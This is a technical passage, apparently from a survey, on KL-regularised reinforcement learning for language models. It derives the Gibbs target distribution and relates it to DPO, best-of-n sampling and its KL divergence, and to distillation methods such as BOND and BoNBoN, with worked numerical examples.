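This means that any method with nearly the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence must produce nearly the Gibbs distribution. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the divergence of the method's distribution from the Gibbs distribution is at most 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into a bound on differences in probability, then implies that the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of responses differ by at most about 7 percentage points.

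The guarantee weakens as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha = 5$, the same shortfall in reward allows a difference of up to about 16 percentage points. The lemma also applies only to policies within the budget. Always answering D gets more reward than the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$, but its KL divergence is nearly six times as large.

Gölz and colleagues treat the budget and the penalty as equivalent formulations, and for one prompt they are. With many prompts, the equivalence depends on how the developer applies the budget. A fixed $\beta$ gives every prompt the same $\alpha$ but lets the divergence vary, so the policy tends to move further from the reference model on prompts where rewards differ more. Setting the same budget for each prompt fixes the divergence and lets $\alpha$ vary. Setting a budget for the average divergence over all prompts again gives every prompt the same $\alpha$.

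### From statistical physics to language models

The formula comes from statistical physics. In a system at fixed temperature, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. Treating $-r(y)$ as the energy and $1/\alpha$ as the temperature gives the reward factor in the Gibbs target. At low temperatures, the system is almost always in its lowest-energy states, which correspond to the highest-reward responses.

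Such a system also minimises its free energy, defined as average energy minus temperature times entropy. Replacing the entropy with minus the KL divergence from a reference distribution turns the free energy into $-J(\pi)$, and its minimum is $-\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln Z$. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) draws this correspondence for investment decisions, with the existing investment policy as the reference distribution, and calls it exact.

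In probability theory, the result is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, after Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan, whose 1975 work concerned the probabilities of rare events. For a function $f$ of the response,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{f}\bigr] = \max_{\pi} \bigl\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \bigr\}$$

Setting $f = \alpha r$ and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the maximum of $J$. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) identifies this formula with the Gibbs variational principle of thermodynamics and applies it to reinforcement learning policies. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same derivation for AI agents that search over several turns, with whole sequences of actions in place of single responses.

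Control theorists derived the exponential form in other ways. Dymetman traces it to work by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007 on control problems with a cost for departing from a system's default behaviour, and to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which corresponds to a uniform reference distribution. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) extends the physical analogy to sequential decisions, where the best achievable return from a given point equals minus a free energy. In Dymetman's view, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results.

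Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to fine-tune sequence models in 2017, with rewards based on music theory, and applied it to dialogue in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed them with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a reward model trained on human choices. They trained the policy with PPO on a modified reward:

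$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the quantity that the Gibbs target makes equal for all responses.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their writing-style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last reason implies that the reference model contains information about good text that the reward does not.

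They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per training step, raising it when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. This is a practical version of the budget formulation. In a test with a known reward function, they used sampling to estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence and compared PPO against the resulting curve.

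### Reward as evidence

The Gibbs formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{\alpha r(y)}$ as the evidence and the Gibbs target as the posterior.

In some cases this is literally true. Suppose $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that people find response $y$ inoffensive. With $\alpha = 1$, the evidence factor is that probability, and the Gibbs target is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive, the posterior gives them 0.75 and 0.25. With $\alpha = 2$, the result is 0.9 and 0.1, as if two independent judges had both found the response inoffensive.

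Here $Z$ is the chance that a random response from the reference model is inoffensive, and $J(\pi)$ cannot exceed $\ln Z$. Statisticians call $J(\pi)$ an evidence lower bound. Variational inference means raising such a bound to bring a simpler distribution close to a posterior, so KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a form of variational inference. Korbak and colleagues place it within "control as inference", a framework in which we treat good behaviour as an observed event and infer which actions would explain it.

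When a reward model is trained on human comparisons, the evidence comes from people's preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}$ is the odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. At $\alpha = 1$, the Gibbs target multiplies the reference model's odds between any two responses by these preference odds. In the four-response example, people prefer D to A by about 20 to 1, and the reference model is 10 times as likely to produce A as D, so the Gibbs target makes D about twice as likely as A.

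Bayes' rule does not require $\alpha = 1$ for such a reward, because the odds that people prefer a response are not the odds that it is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* therefore calls the factor a "pseudo-likelihood". Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little help in setting the parameters of a training run. It gives an interpretation of $\alpha$ but no way to choose the right value.

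Successive steps add up, as in Bayesian updating. Applying the reward with strength $\alpha_1$ and then using the result as the reference model for a step of strength $\alpha_2$ gives the Gibbs target at $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. The same happens when developers replace the reference model with a recent checkpoint between rounds of training. If each round reached its target, ten rounds at $\alpha = 1$ would produce the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 10$ relative to the original model. The sequence would move towards the argmax target even though the penalty in each round was moderate.

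*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this additive property to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning normally trains a model to give all the probability to the next token of an example solution. The paper shows that this is the limit $\alpha \to \infty$ of a Gibbs target with a reward of 1 for the example's token and 0 for the rest. *GIFT* instead trains towards a target with finite $\alpha$, which raises the probability of the example's token but preserves the relative odds of the others. After the same reinforcement learning stage, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model prepared this way averaged 59.55% on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, about 4.5 percentage points more than with ordinary fine-tuning. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 39.07% with *GIFT* and 34.12% with ordinary fine-tuning.

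### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view most for separating modelling from inference. Modelling means defining the distribution the system should have, and inference means finding a way to sample from it, whether by training a new model or by changing how the old one generates text. A bad result can come from a poor target or from a poor approximation to a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

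The target need not have the Gibbs form at a finite $\alpha$. If a dialogue system must never curse, a developer can remove every response that contains a curse from the reference distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities. The simplest way to sample from this target is to generate responses from the reference model and discard any that contain a curse. A model trained to imitate the remaining responses can also approximate the target.

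Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) use a less familiar target in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. To find rare bad outputs during training, they reverse the sign of the reward and define a target proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{-c\,r(y)}$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $c$ is a positive constant. A second model learns to sample from this target, and training then lowers the policy's probability of producing those outputs.

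They tested the idea on a small language model with responses of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress, because it rarely sampled the remaining bad outputs. The new method kept reducing the probability, with almost no difference in average reward.

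The second model should find many kinds of bad output, so its training minimises the forward KL, which heavily penalises missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning would have minimised the reverse KL, which penalises such omissions only lightly. The choice matters only when the model cannot match the target exactly, because otherwise both divergences have the same minimum.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that reward maximisation without a KL term leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL-regularised reinforcement learning succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

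The derivation supports only part of this argument. For a fixed reference model, reward and $\alpha$, maximising $J$ and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\alpha)$ are the same problem, so no result from this objective can show that one description is right and the other wrong. The Bayesian description is more useful for designing alternatives because it makes the target explicit, but it doesn't establish that the Gibbs target is the best choice.

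### Direct preference optimisation

The Gibbs formula gives the best policy for a reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned it around to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\alpha(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

This looks unhelpful, because $Z$ is too expensive to compute for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels:

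$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\alpha(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\alpha(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In the four-response example, D is about 5.86 times as likely under the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$ as under the reference model, and A is about 0.29 times as likely. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 3, which is also the difference between the rewards of D and A.

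Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, replaces the unknown $\pi_\alpha$ with the policy being trained and fits it to the recorded human choices. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Averaged over the data, this is the usual reward-model loss, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the scores. Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Training needs no separate reward model and no new samples from the policy.

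Rafailov and colleagues prove that, with this substitution, a policy can represent every family of rewards that differ only by a constant and so share a Gibbs target. Within each family, exactly one reward makes $Z = 1$, and for that reward $r(y) = \beta \ln (\pi_\alpha(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Minimising the DPO loss recovers the Gibbs target for the reward behind people's choices if those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are enough comparisons covering all the responses, and the network is sufficiently flexible.

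Real datasets are less complete. If two responses are compared only once and neither appears in any other pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-ratios grows, so no finite gap is optimal. The policy can then move well past the Gibbs target for the intended $\beta$, even though $\beta$ appears in the loss.

DPO and PPO with a KL penalty have the same target in theory. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared methods across 22 training runs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Since the two methods share a target, the gap must come from how closely each algorithm approached it.

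Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO and reinforcement learning are not interchangeable in practice, because DPO corresponds to minimising the forward KL to the Gibbs target while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL. A network that cannot represent the target would then spread its probability too widely under DPO, including over poor responses that lie between good ones, whereas under reinforcement learning it would concentrate on the target's main peaks. They propose a method that estimates the reverse KL from samples of the reference model, and in their experiments it outperformed both DPO and PPO.

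## What best-of-n sampling recovers

Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. With finitely many draws, it can miss the best response, so its output is still random even though the method resembles a search for the argmax target. Its output distribution has an exact formula, which we can compare with both targets.

### The distribution for a finite number of draws

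Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the reference model has a reward no higher than $r(y)$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The highest reward among $n$ draws is at most $r(y)$ only if every draw has a reward of at most $r(y)$. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability $F(y)^n$. By the same reasoning, the highest reward is strictly below $r(y)$ with probability $F^-(y)^n$. Subtracting gives the probability that the winning reward is exactly $r(y)$. If no two responses share a reward, that is also the probability of returning $y$:

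$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula and uses it to study how much the best-of-n policy differs from the reference model.

In the four-response example, $F$ is 0.50 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.95 for C and 1 for D. With $n = 4$, the method returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability $0.5^4 \approx 0.063$. It returns B with probability $0.8^4 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.347$.

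| n | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.098 | 1.208 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.713 | 0.566 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.412 | 0.560 | 2.532 | 1.702 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 2.962 | 2.795 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.000 | 2.996 |

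The Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$ has an expected reward of 1.763 and a divergence of 0.531 nats, which is more reward and less divergence than best-of-4. It returns the worst response, A, 15% of the time and the best response, D, 29% of the time, compared with 6% and 19% for best-of-4. A Gibbs target with the same divergence as best-of-4 would have $\alpha \approx 1.03$ and an expected reward of about 1.80.

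As $n$ grows, $F(y)^n$ shrinks to zero for every response below the top reward, and best-of-n approaches the argmax target. It never reaches that target with finitely many draws, because all $n$ draws could be the same bad response. If the reference model gives a top-scoring response with probability $p$, best-of-n returns one with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. Reaching 99% takes 90 draws in the example. If $p$ is one in a million, an even chance takes about 693,000 draws, however large the best response's lead in reward. For the Gibbs target, the lead matters. An even chance requires an $\alpha$ of about 13.8 when the lead is one point and about 6.9 when it is two.

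If several responses tie for the top score and the method picks at random among the tied draws, best-of-n and the Gibbs target both approach the reference model conditioned on a top-scoring response. Both families of distributions start at the reference model and end at this limit, but they generally pass through different distributions in between.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

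When rewards are distinct, $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the difference of powers factors into

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} F(y)^{n-1-i}\, F^-(y)^{i}$$

Each of the $n$ terms in the sum is at most one, so best-of-n makes a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most $\ln n$. In the example with $n = 4$, D becomes 3.7 times as likely.

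A language model usually spreads its probability over so many long responses that no single one matters much. $F^-$ and $F$ are then nearly equal, all the terms in the sum are close to $F(y)^{n-1}$, and

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) \approx n\, F(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

This is exact, as a formula for densities, when rewards vary continuously. The KL divergence then follows in two steps. Under the reference model, $u = F(y)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

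$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many papers, including the scaling-law study by Gao and colleagues, treated $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base language model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. The bound follows from giving each response a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, with the slices ordered by increasing reward and each as wide as its response's probability under the base model. Drawing $n$ uniform numbers and returning the response whose slice contains the largest one is then equivalent to best-of-n. The distribution of the largest number has a KL divergence of exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ from the uniform distribution. Treating all the numbers in a slice as one response discards information, which cannot increase the divergence.

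In the example, the bound is 0.636 nats at $n = 4$, while the true divergence is 0.566. At $n = 64$, the bound is 3.17 and the true divergence is 2.79. The bound keeps rising with $n$, but the true divergence cannot exceed $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but the bound is 3.6 at $n = 100$.

The formula works well when repeated draws are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no response has a probability above $\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and 1,000 draws, this bound is about 0.002 nats. The formula works badly for prompts with short, predictable answers. When they tested a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already noticeably overestimated the divergence at about 20 draws. Their estimator corrects for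 this by using the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned. Published comparisons that rely on the formula overestimate the divergence of best-of-n and therefore understate how good a trade-off it offers.

For long responses, fixing $n$ fixes the KL divergence at nearly the same value for every prompt, whatever the scale of the rewards. In this respect, best-of-n is more like setting a separate KL budget for each prompt than using a fixed penalty weight.

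### A Gibbs target for a different reward

Best-of-n is itself the solution to a KL-regularised reinforcement learning problem, although the reward in that problem is not $r$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, obtain this by writing $F(y)^{n-1}$ as an exponential:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(n-1) \ln F(y)}$$

The best-of-n distribution is a Gibbs target with reward $\ln F(y)$ and $\alpha = n - 1$, or equivalently $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, so more draws correspond to a weaker KL penalty.

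The identity holds exactly for continuous rewards. Otherwise, repeated draws of the same response add a correction of between 0 and $\ln n/(n-1)$ to the reward. Leaving it out of the four-response example would give D a probability of 0.127 at $n = 4$ instead of the correct 0.185, but Sessa and colleagues found that it made little difference when they trained language models.

The reward $\ln F$ depends only on how a response ranks among the reference model's responses, so rescaling $r$ does not change it. It also rises steeply for poor responses and flattens for good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds $\ln 2$, as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Best-of-n is therefore much better at avoiding bad responses than at separating good ones from the very best. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make $\ln F$ harder to exploit than the raw reward.

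A close relative of this reward explains why best-of-n does so well in head-to-head comparisons. The win rate of a policy is the probability that its response scores higher than a random response from the reference model. For continuous rewards, that is the average of $F(y)$ over the policy's responses. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Since the win rate is just an expected reward with $F$ as the reward, the answer is the Gibbs target

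$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{c F(y)}$$

where the constant $c$ sets the divergence.

Best-of-n has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$ against a single draw from the same model, because all $n+1$ draws are equally likely to be the best. With two draws that is 66.7%, compared with 67.6% for the optimal policy with the same divergence. With four draws the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%. Gui and colleagues report that the difference is always below one percentage point and is largest at $n = 2$. The difference is small for large $n$ because almost all the probability is then where $F$ is close to one, and $\ln F$ is approximately $F - 1$ there.

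Another simple method is to keep drawing until a response reaches a chosen reward threshold. This samples from the reference model conditioned on passing the threshold, which is the Gibbs limit $\alpha \to \infty$ for a pass-or-fail reward. At the same divergence as best-of-4, this method wins only about 74% of the time but needs fewer than two draws on average. Beirami and colleagues recommend neither method for every purpose, because best-of-n gives a better win rate for its divergence while the threshold method raises reward with fewer draws.

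Best-of-n can have a nearly optimal win rate and still give different responses from the optimal policy. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose reference probabilities, from worst to best, are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If ties count as half a win, the comparison at $n = 3$ is as follows.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
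| Best-of-3 | 0.027 | 0.702 | 0.271 | 68.3% | 0.315 |
| Gibbs target for win rate | 0.062 | 0.599 | 0.339 | 69.1% | 0.315 |

The win rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the probability of the middle response differs by about ten. This is consistent with the lemma by Yang and colleagues that a nearly optimal policy must be close to the Gibbs target. With $\alpha$ at about 3.5 and a shortfall of 0.008, the lemma allows probabilities to differ by up to 12 percentage points.

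Win rate is also a different goal from expected reward. It suits cases where the only evidence is which of two responses people prefer. When the size of the reward is meaningful, as with the share of unit tests a program passes, a wide win should count for more than a narrow one. Win rate ignores this difference, a limitation that Gui and colleagues acknowledge. In such cases the Gibbs target for $r$ has higher expected reward at the same divergence, as in the four-response example.

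### When the two distributions coincide

For best-of-n to equal a Gibbs target for the original reward, $F^{n-1}$ must be proportional to $e^{\alpha r}$. This fixes the distribution of rewards under the reference model. Writing $b$ for the highest reward, the probability of a reward no higher than $t$ must be

$$P(r \le t) = e^{\alpha (t - b)/(n-1)} \quad \text{for } t \le b$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when independent draws have distinct rewards with probability one, best-of-$n$ sampling with two or more draws matches a Gibbs target if and only if the shortfall $b - r$ from the maximum reward $b$ follows an exponential distribution. Rewards are then densest just below the maximum and become less common as they decrease. If the average shortfall is one point, best-of-$n$ sampling matches the Gibbs target at $\alpha = n - 1$, so two draws give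 $\alpha = 1$ and eleven give $\alpha = 10$.

Real reward scores may not follow this distribution. Faria and Smith plotted reward-model scores for 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems and could fit each plot with two overlapping bell curves.

Pass-or-fail rewards are a second exact case, which the theorem leaves out because it assumes distinct rewards. With only two reward levels, any method that raises the chance of passing and keeps the ratios within each level produces a Gibbs target for some $\alpha$. If the reference model passes with probability $p$, best-of-n matches

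$$e^{\alpha} = \frac{1 - (1-p)^n}{(1-p)^n} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the reference model passes a prompt 10% of the time, best-of-10 passes it 65% of the time, which corresponds to $\alpha \approx 2.8$. If the reference model passes half the time, the matching $\alpha$ is about 6.9. For very hard prompts, $\alpha$ approaches $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The same $n$ therefore corresponds to a different $\alpha$ depending on the prompt's difficulty, with stronger reweighting on easier prompts.

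Between these exact cases, the mismatch can be small. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* considers $d$ equally likely responses whose rewards follow the exponential pattern as closely as a finite set allows. For at least four draws, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the Gibbs target is about

$$\frac{n}{8(n-2)\,d^2}$$

With ten draws and 100 responses, that is 0.000016 nats. Yang and colleagues compared the two distributions numerically at the same KL budget, using randomly generated reference models and rewards. For every $n$ up to 1,000, the divergence between them stayed below 0.01 nats with more than 1,000 possible responses, and below 0.5 nats with fewer than ten. These divergences may be smaller than usual because the rewards were logarithms of random probabilities. The logarithm of a uniform random number falls short of its maximum by an exponentially distributed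 amount, which is exactly the condition that makes the two distributions coincide.

### Long responses

Yang and colleagues also prove that the two methods become similar as responses get longer. They assume that a response has $m$ tokens, that each token is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for the tokens. The number of draws grows with length as $n = e^{m\delta}$, and the Gibbs target gets a budget of $\delta$ nats per token. Then

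$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\Vert\, \pi_\alpha) \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty$$

The proof starts from the probability that a random response has an average reward per token of at least $s$. This falls roughly as $e^{-mJ(s)}$, where $J(s)$ is the smallest KL divergence per token that would make $s$ the expected average. The best of $e^{m\delta}$ draws therefore reaches about the level where $J(s) = \delta$. The Gibbs target with a KL budget of $\delta$ per token reaches the same level. Since best-of-n stays within that budget and earns nearly the same reward, the lemma on nearly optimal policies implies that its distribution is close to the Gibbs target.

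Independent tokens are a poor model of language. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to tokens that depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, so that the text forms a Markov chain. The chain must be able to move from any context to any other without falling into a fixed cycle, and the reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring contexts. A penalty for repeating words can have this form, but a reward for a correct final answer does not, because it depends on the whole response.

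The required number of draws is another limitation. With a modest budget of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs about 22,000 draws, and a 1,000-token response needs about $5 \times 10^{21}$. At any practical $n$, the longer the response, the less best-of-n can change each token's probabilities.

The theorem also concerns the divergence per token, and the total can still grow. Under the Gibbs target, the total reward of an $m$-token response varies from sample to sample by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, while the reward of the best of $e^{m\delta}$ draws varies by an amount that does not grow with $m$. This difference makes the total divergence increase roughly as $\frac{1}{2}\ln m$, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 adds about 2.3 nats. The increase is negligible per token, but the two distributions over whole responses do not converge.

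Best-of-n can also differ from the Gibbs target in whether tokens are independent, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. Their reference model draws two tokens independently, and one of the three possible tokens has the highest reward. The tokens remain independent under the Gibbs target, but best-of-2 makes them dependent because it selects whole responses. Under best-of-2, each token is the high-reward one 33.4% of the time. If the tokens were independent, both would be high-reward 11.2% of the time, but this happens only 7.8% of the time.

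### An effective α for each n

Faria and Smith propose a rule for converting $n$ into an inverse temperature. Suppose that rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying by $e^{\alpha r}$ then moves the mean to $\mu + \alpha\sigma^2$ and leaves the standard deviation at $\sigma$. For large $n$, the most likely value of the highest of $n$ rewards is approximately

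$$\mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln n} - \frac{\ln\ln n + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}}\right)$$

Setting the two locations equal gives an effective $\alpha$ equal to the expression in brackets divided by $\sigma$. In the example with two overlapping bell curves, the rule is applied to the wider curve alone, with $n$ replaced by the expected number of draws from that curve.

The table tests the rule for a single normal distribution. Means are distances above $\mu$, and both means and spreads are in units of $\sigma$.

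| n | Effective α, in units of 1/σ | Mean, Gibbs target | Mean, best-of-n | Spread, Gibbs target | Spread, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.51 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.24 | 1 | 0.35 |

Best-of-n and its matching Gibbs target have similar mean scores, but best-of-n is more consistent, producing fewer poor responses and fewer outstanding ones. At $n = 100$, about 10% of best-of-n outputs score less than two standard deviations above the reference mean, compared with 36% of Gibbs samples. About 13% of best-of-n outputs score more than three standard deviations above it, compared with 26% of Gibbs samples. The KL divergence of best-of-100 from the Gibbs target is about 0.48 nats.

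Faria and Smith acknowledge that their derivation needs strong assumptions and does not capture the variance, so the formula is best read as a rough guide to location. In the formula, extra draws increase the pressure on the reward slowly, with a rise from 100 draws to 10,000 raising the effective $\alpha$ only from 2.37 to 3.74, in units of $1/\sigma$. The effective $\alpha$ is also smaller on prompts where rewards vary more, as we would expect from a method that holds the divergence roughly constant.

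The main practical difference is that more computation brings a Gibbs sampler with fixed $\alpha$ closer to its target, but changes the target of best-of-n. This change can lead to over-optimisation if the reward is a proxy. Soft best-of-n picks among the draws at random with weights $e^{\alpha r}$, so its target does not depend on the computation budget.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

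Best-of-n takes $n$ times as much compute as an ordinary response for every prompt. Distillation moves the extra computation into training by teaching a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would return.

The simplest approach is to collect winning responses and fine-tune the model on them. This minimises the forward KL from the best-of-n distribution to the model. Gui and colleagues found that it improved the model only marginally, because it discards the other $n - 1$ responses. They also tried training on the gap between the best and worst of the $n$ draws. For continuous rewards, best-of-n widens the difference in log-probability between these two responses by an average of

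$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

relative to the reference model. With eight draws that is about 18 nats. A model can match this gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one falls further, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Their method, BoNBoN, adds the two training losses together, so the model must also keep the winning responses likely.

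The BoNBoN experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarisation, with eight draws per prompt. BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85% on dialogue, where exact best-of-8 would have 89%, and response length changed little. At similar win rates, versions of DPO and a related method nearly doubled the average length. The experiments used the same reward model to select the training responses and score the results, so they measure how well the model imitated best-of-n but give little evidence of what people would prefer.

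Sessa and colleagues instead minimise a weighted average of the forward and reverse KL. The forward part is again fine-tuning on winners. The reverse part is reinforcement learning with $\ln F$ as the reward. The training algorithm estimates $F$ as the share of reference samples that score no higher than the policy's response. On a summarisation task with $n = 8$, equal weights reduced both divergences, whereas the forward KL alone raised the rank of the policy's responses more slowly.

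Iterated best-of-n methods avoid large values of $n$ by working in rounds. The best of $n$ winners, each chosen from its own group of $n$ draws, is the best of all $n^2$ draws. Repeating best-of-2 for ten rounds therefore gives best-of-1,024. The values of $n$ multiply over successive best-of-n steps, while the values of $\alpha$ add over successive Gibbs steps.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs only one sample from the policy and two from the anchor, a slowly updated copy of the policy. A policy response that scores below both anchor samples gets a reward of $-\ln 16$, and any other response gets zero. A response of median quality scores below both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\frac{1}{4}\ln 16 = \ln\frac{1}{2}$, which equals $\ln F$ at the median. On a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than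 REINFORCE with any of four penalty weights between 0.001 and 1. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

Because the anchor keeps moving, no fixed $n$ describes where this kind of training ends up. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, study the limit. If each round simply replaces the model with its own best-of-n version, the process converges to the argmax target. They also analyse a variant that mixes some of the original reference model back in after every round. Ignoring repeated draws, its limit $\pi_*$ satisfies

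$$\pi_*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, F_*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $F_*(y)$ is the probability that a response from $\pi_*$ itself scores no higher than $y$, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger pull towards the reference model. This resembles the best-of-n formula, except that the policy competes against itself.

The argmax target always satisfies this equation, because $F_*$ is then zero for every lower-reward response. With two equally likely responses and $\beta \le 1$, it is the only solution the process can reach from the reference model, so the mixing is too weak to keep the worse response from disappearing. With a larger $\beta$, both responses remain.

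## Sampling from the Gibbs target at inference time

Several methods keep $\alpha$ fixed and, unlike best-of-n, use extra computation to get closer to the Gibbs target. The amount of computation they need depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference model produces responses that are likely under the target.

### Why exact sampling is hard

Comparing two finished responses is easy, because $Z$ cancels when we divide one Gibbs probability by the other. Writing a new response token by token is harder, because it requires the Gibbs target's next-token probabilities. For an unfinished text, or prefix, $s$, let

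$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{\alpha r(y)} \mid y \text{ starts with } s\bigr]$$

The Gibbs target then gives the next token $a$ the probability

$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{V(sa)}{V(s)}$$

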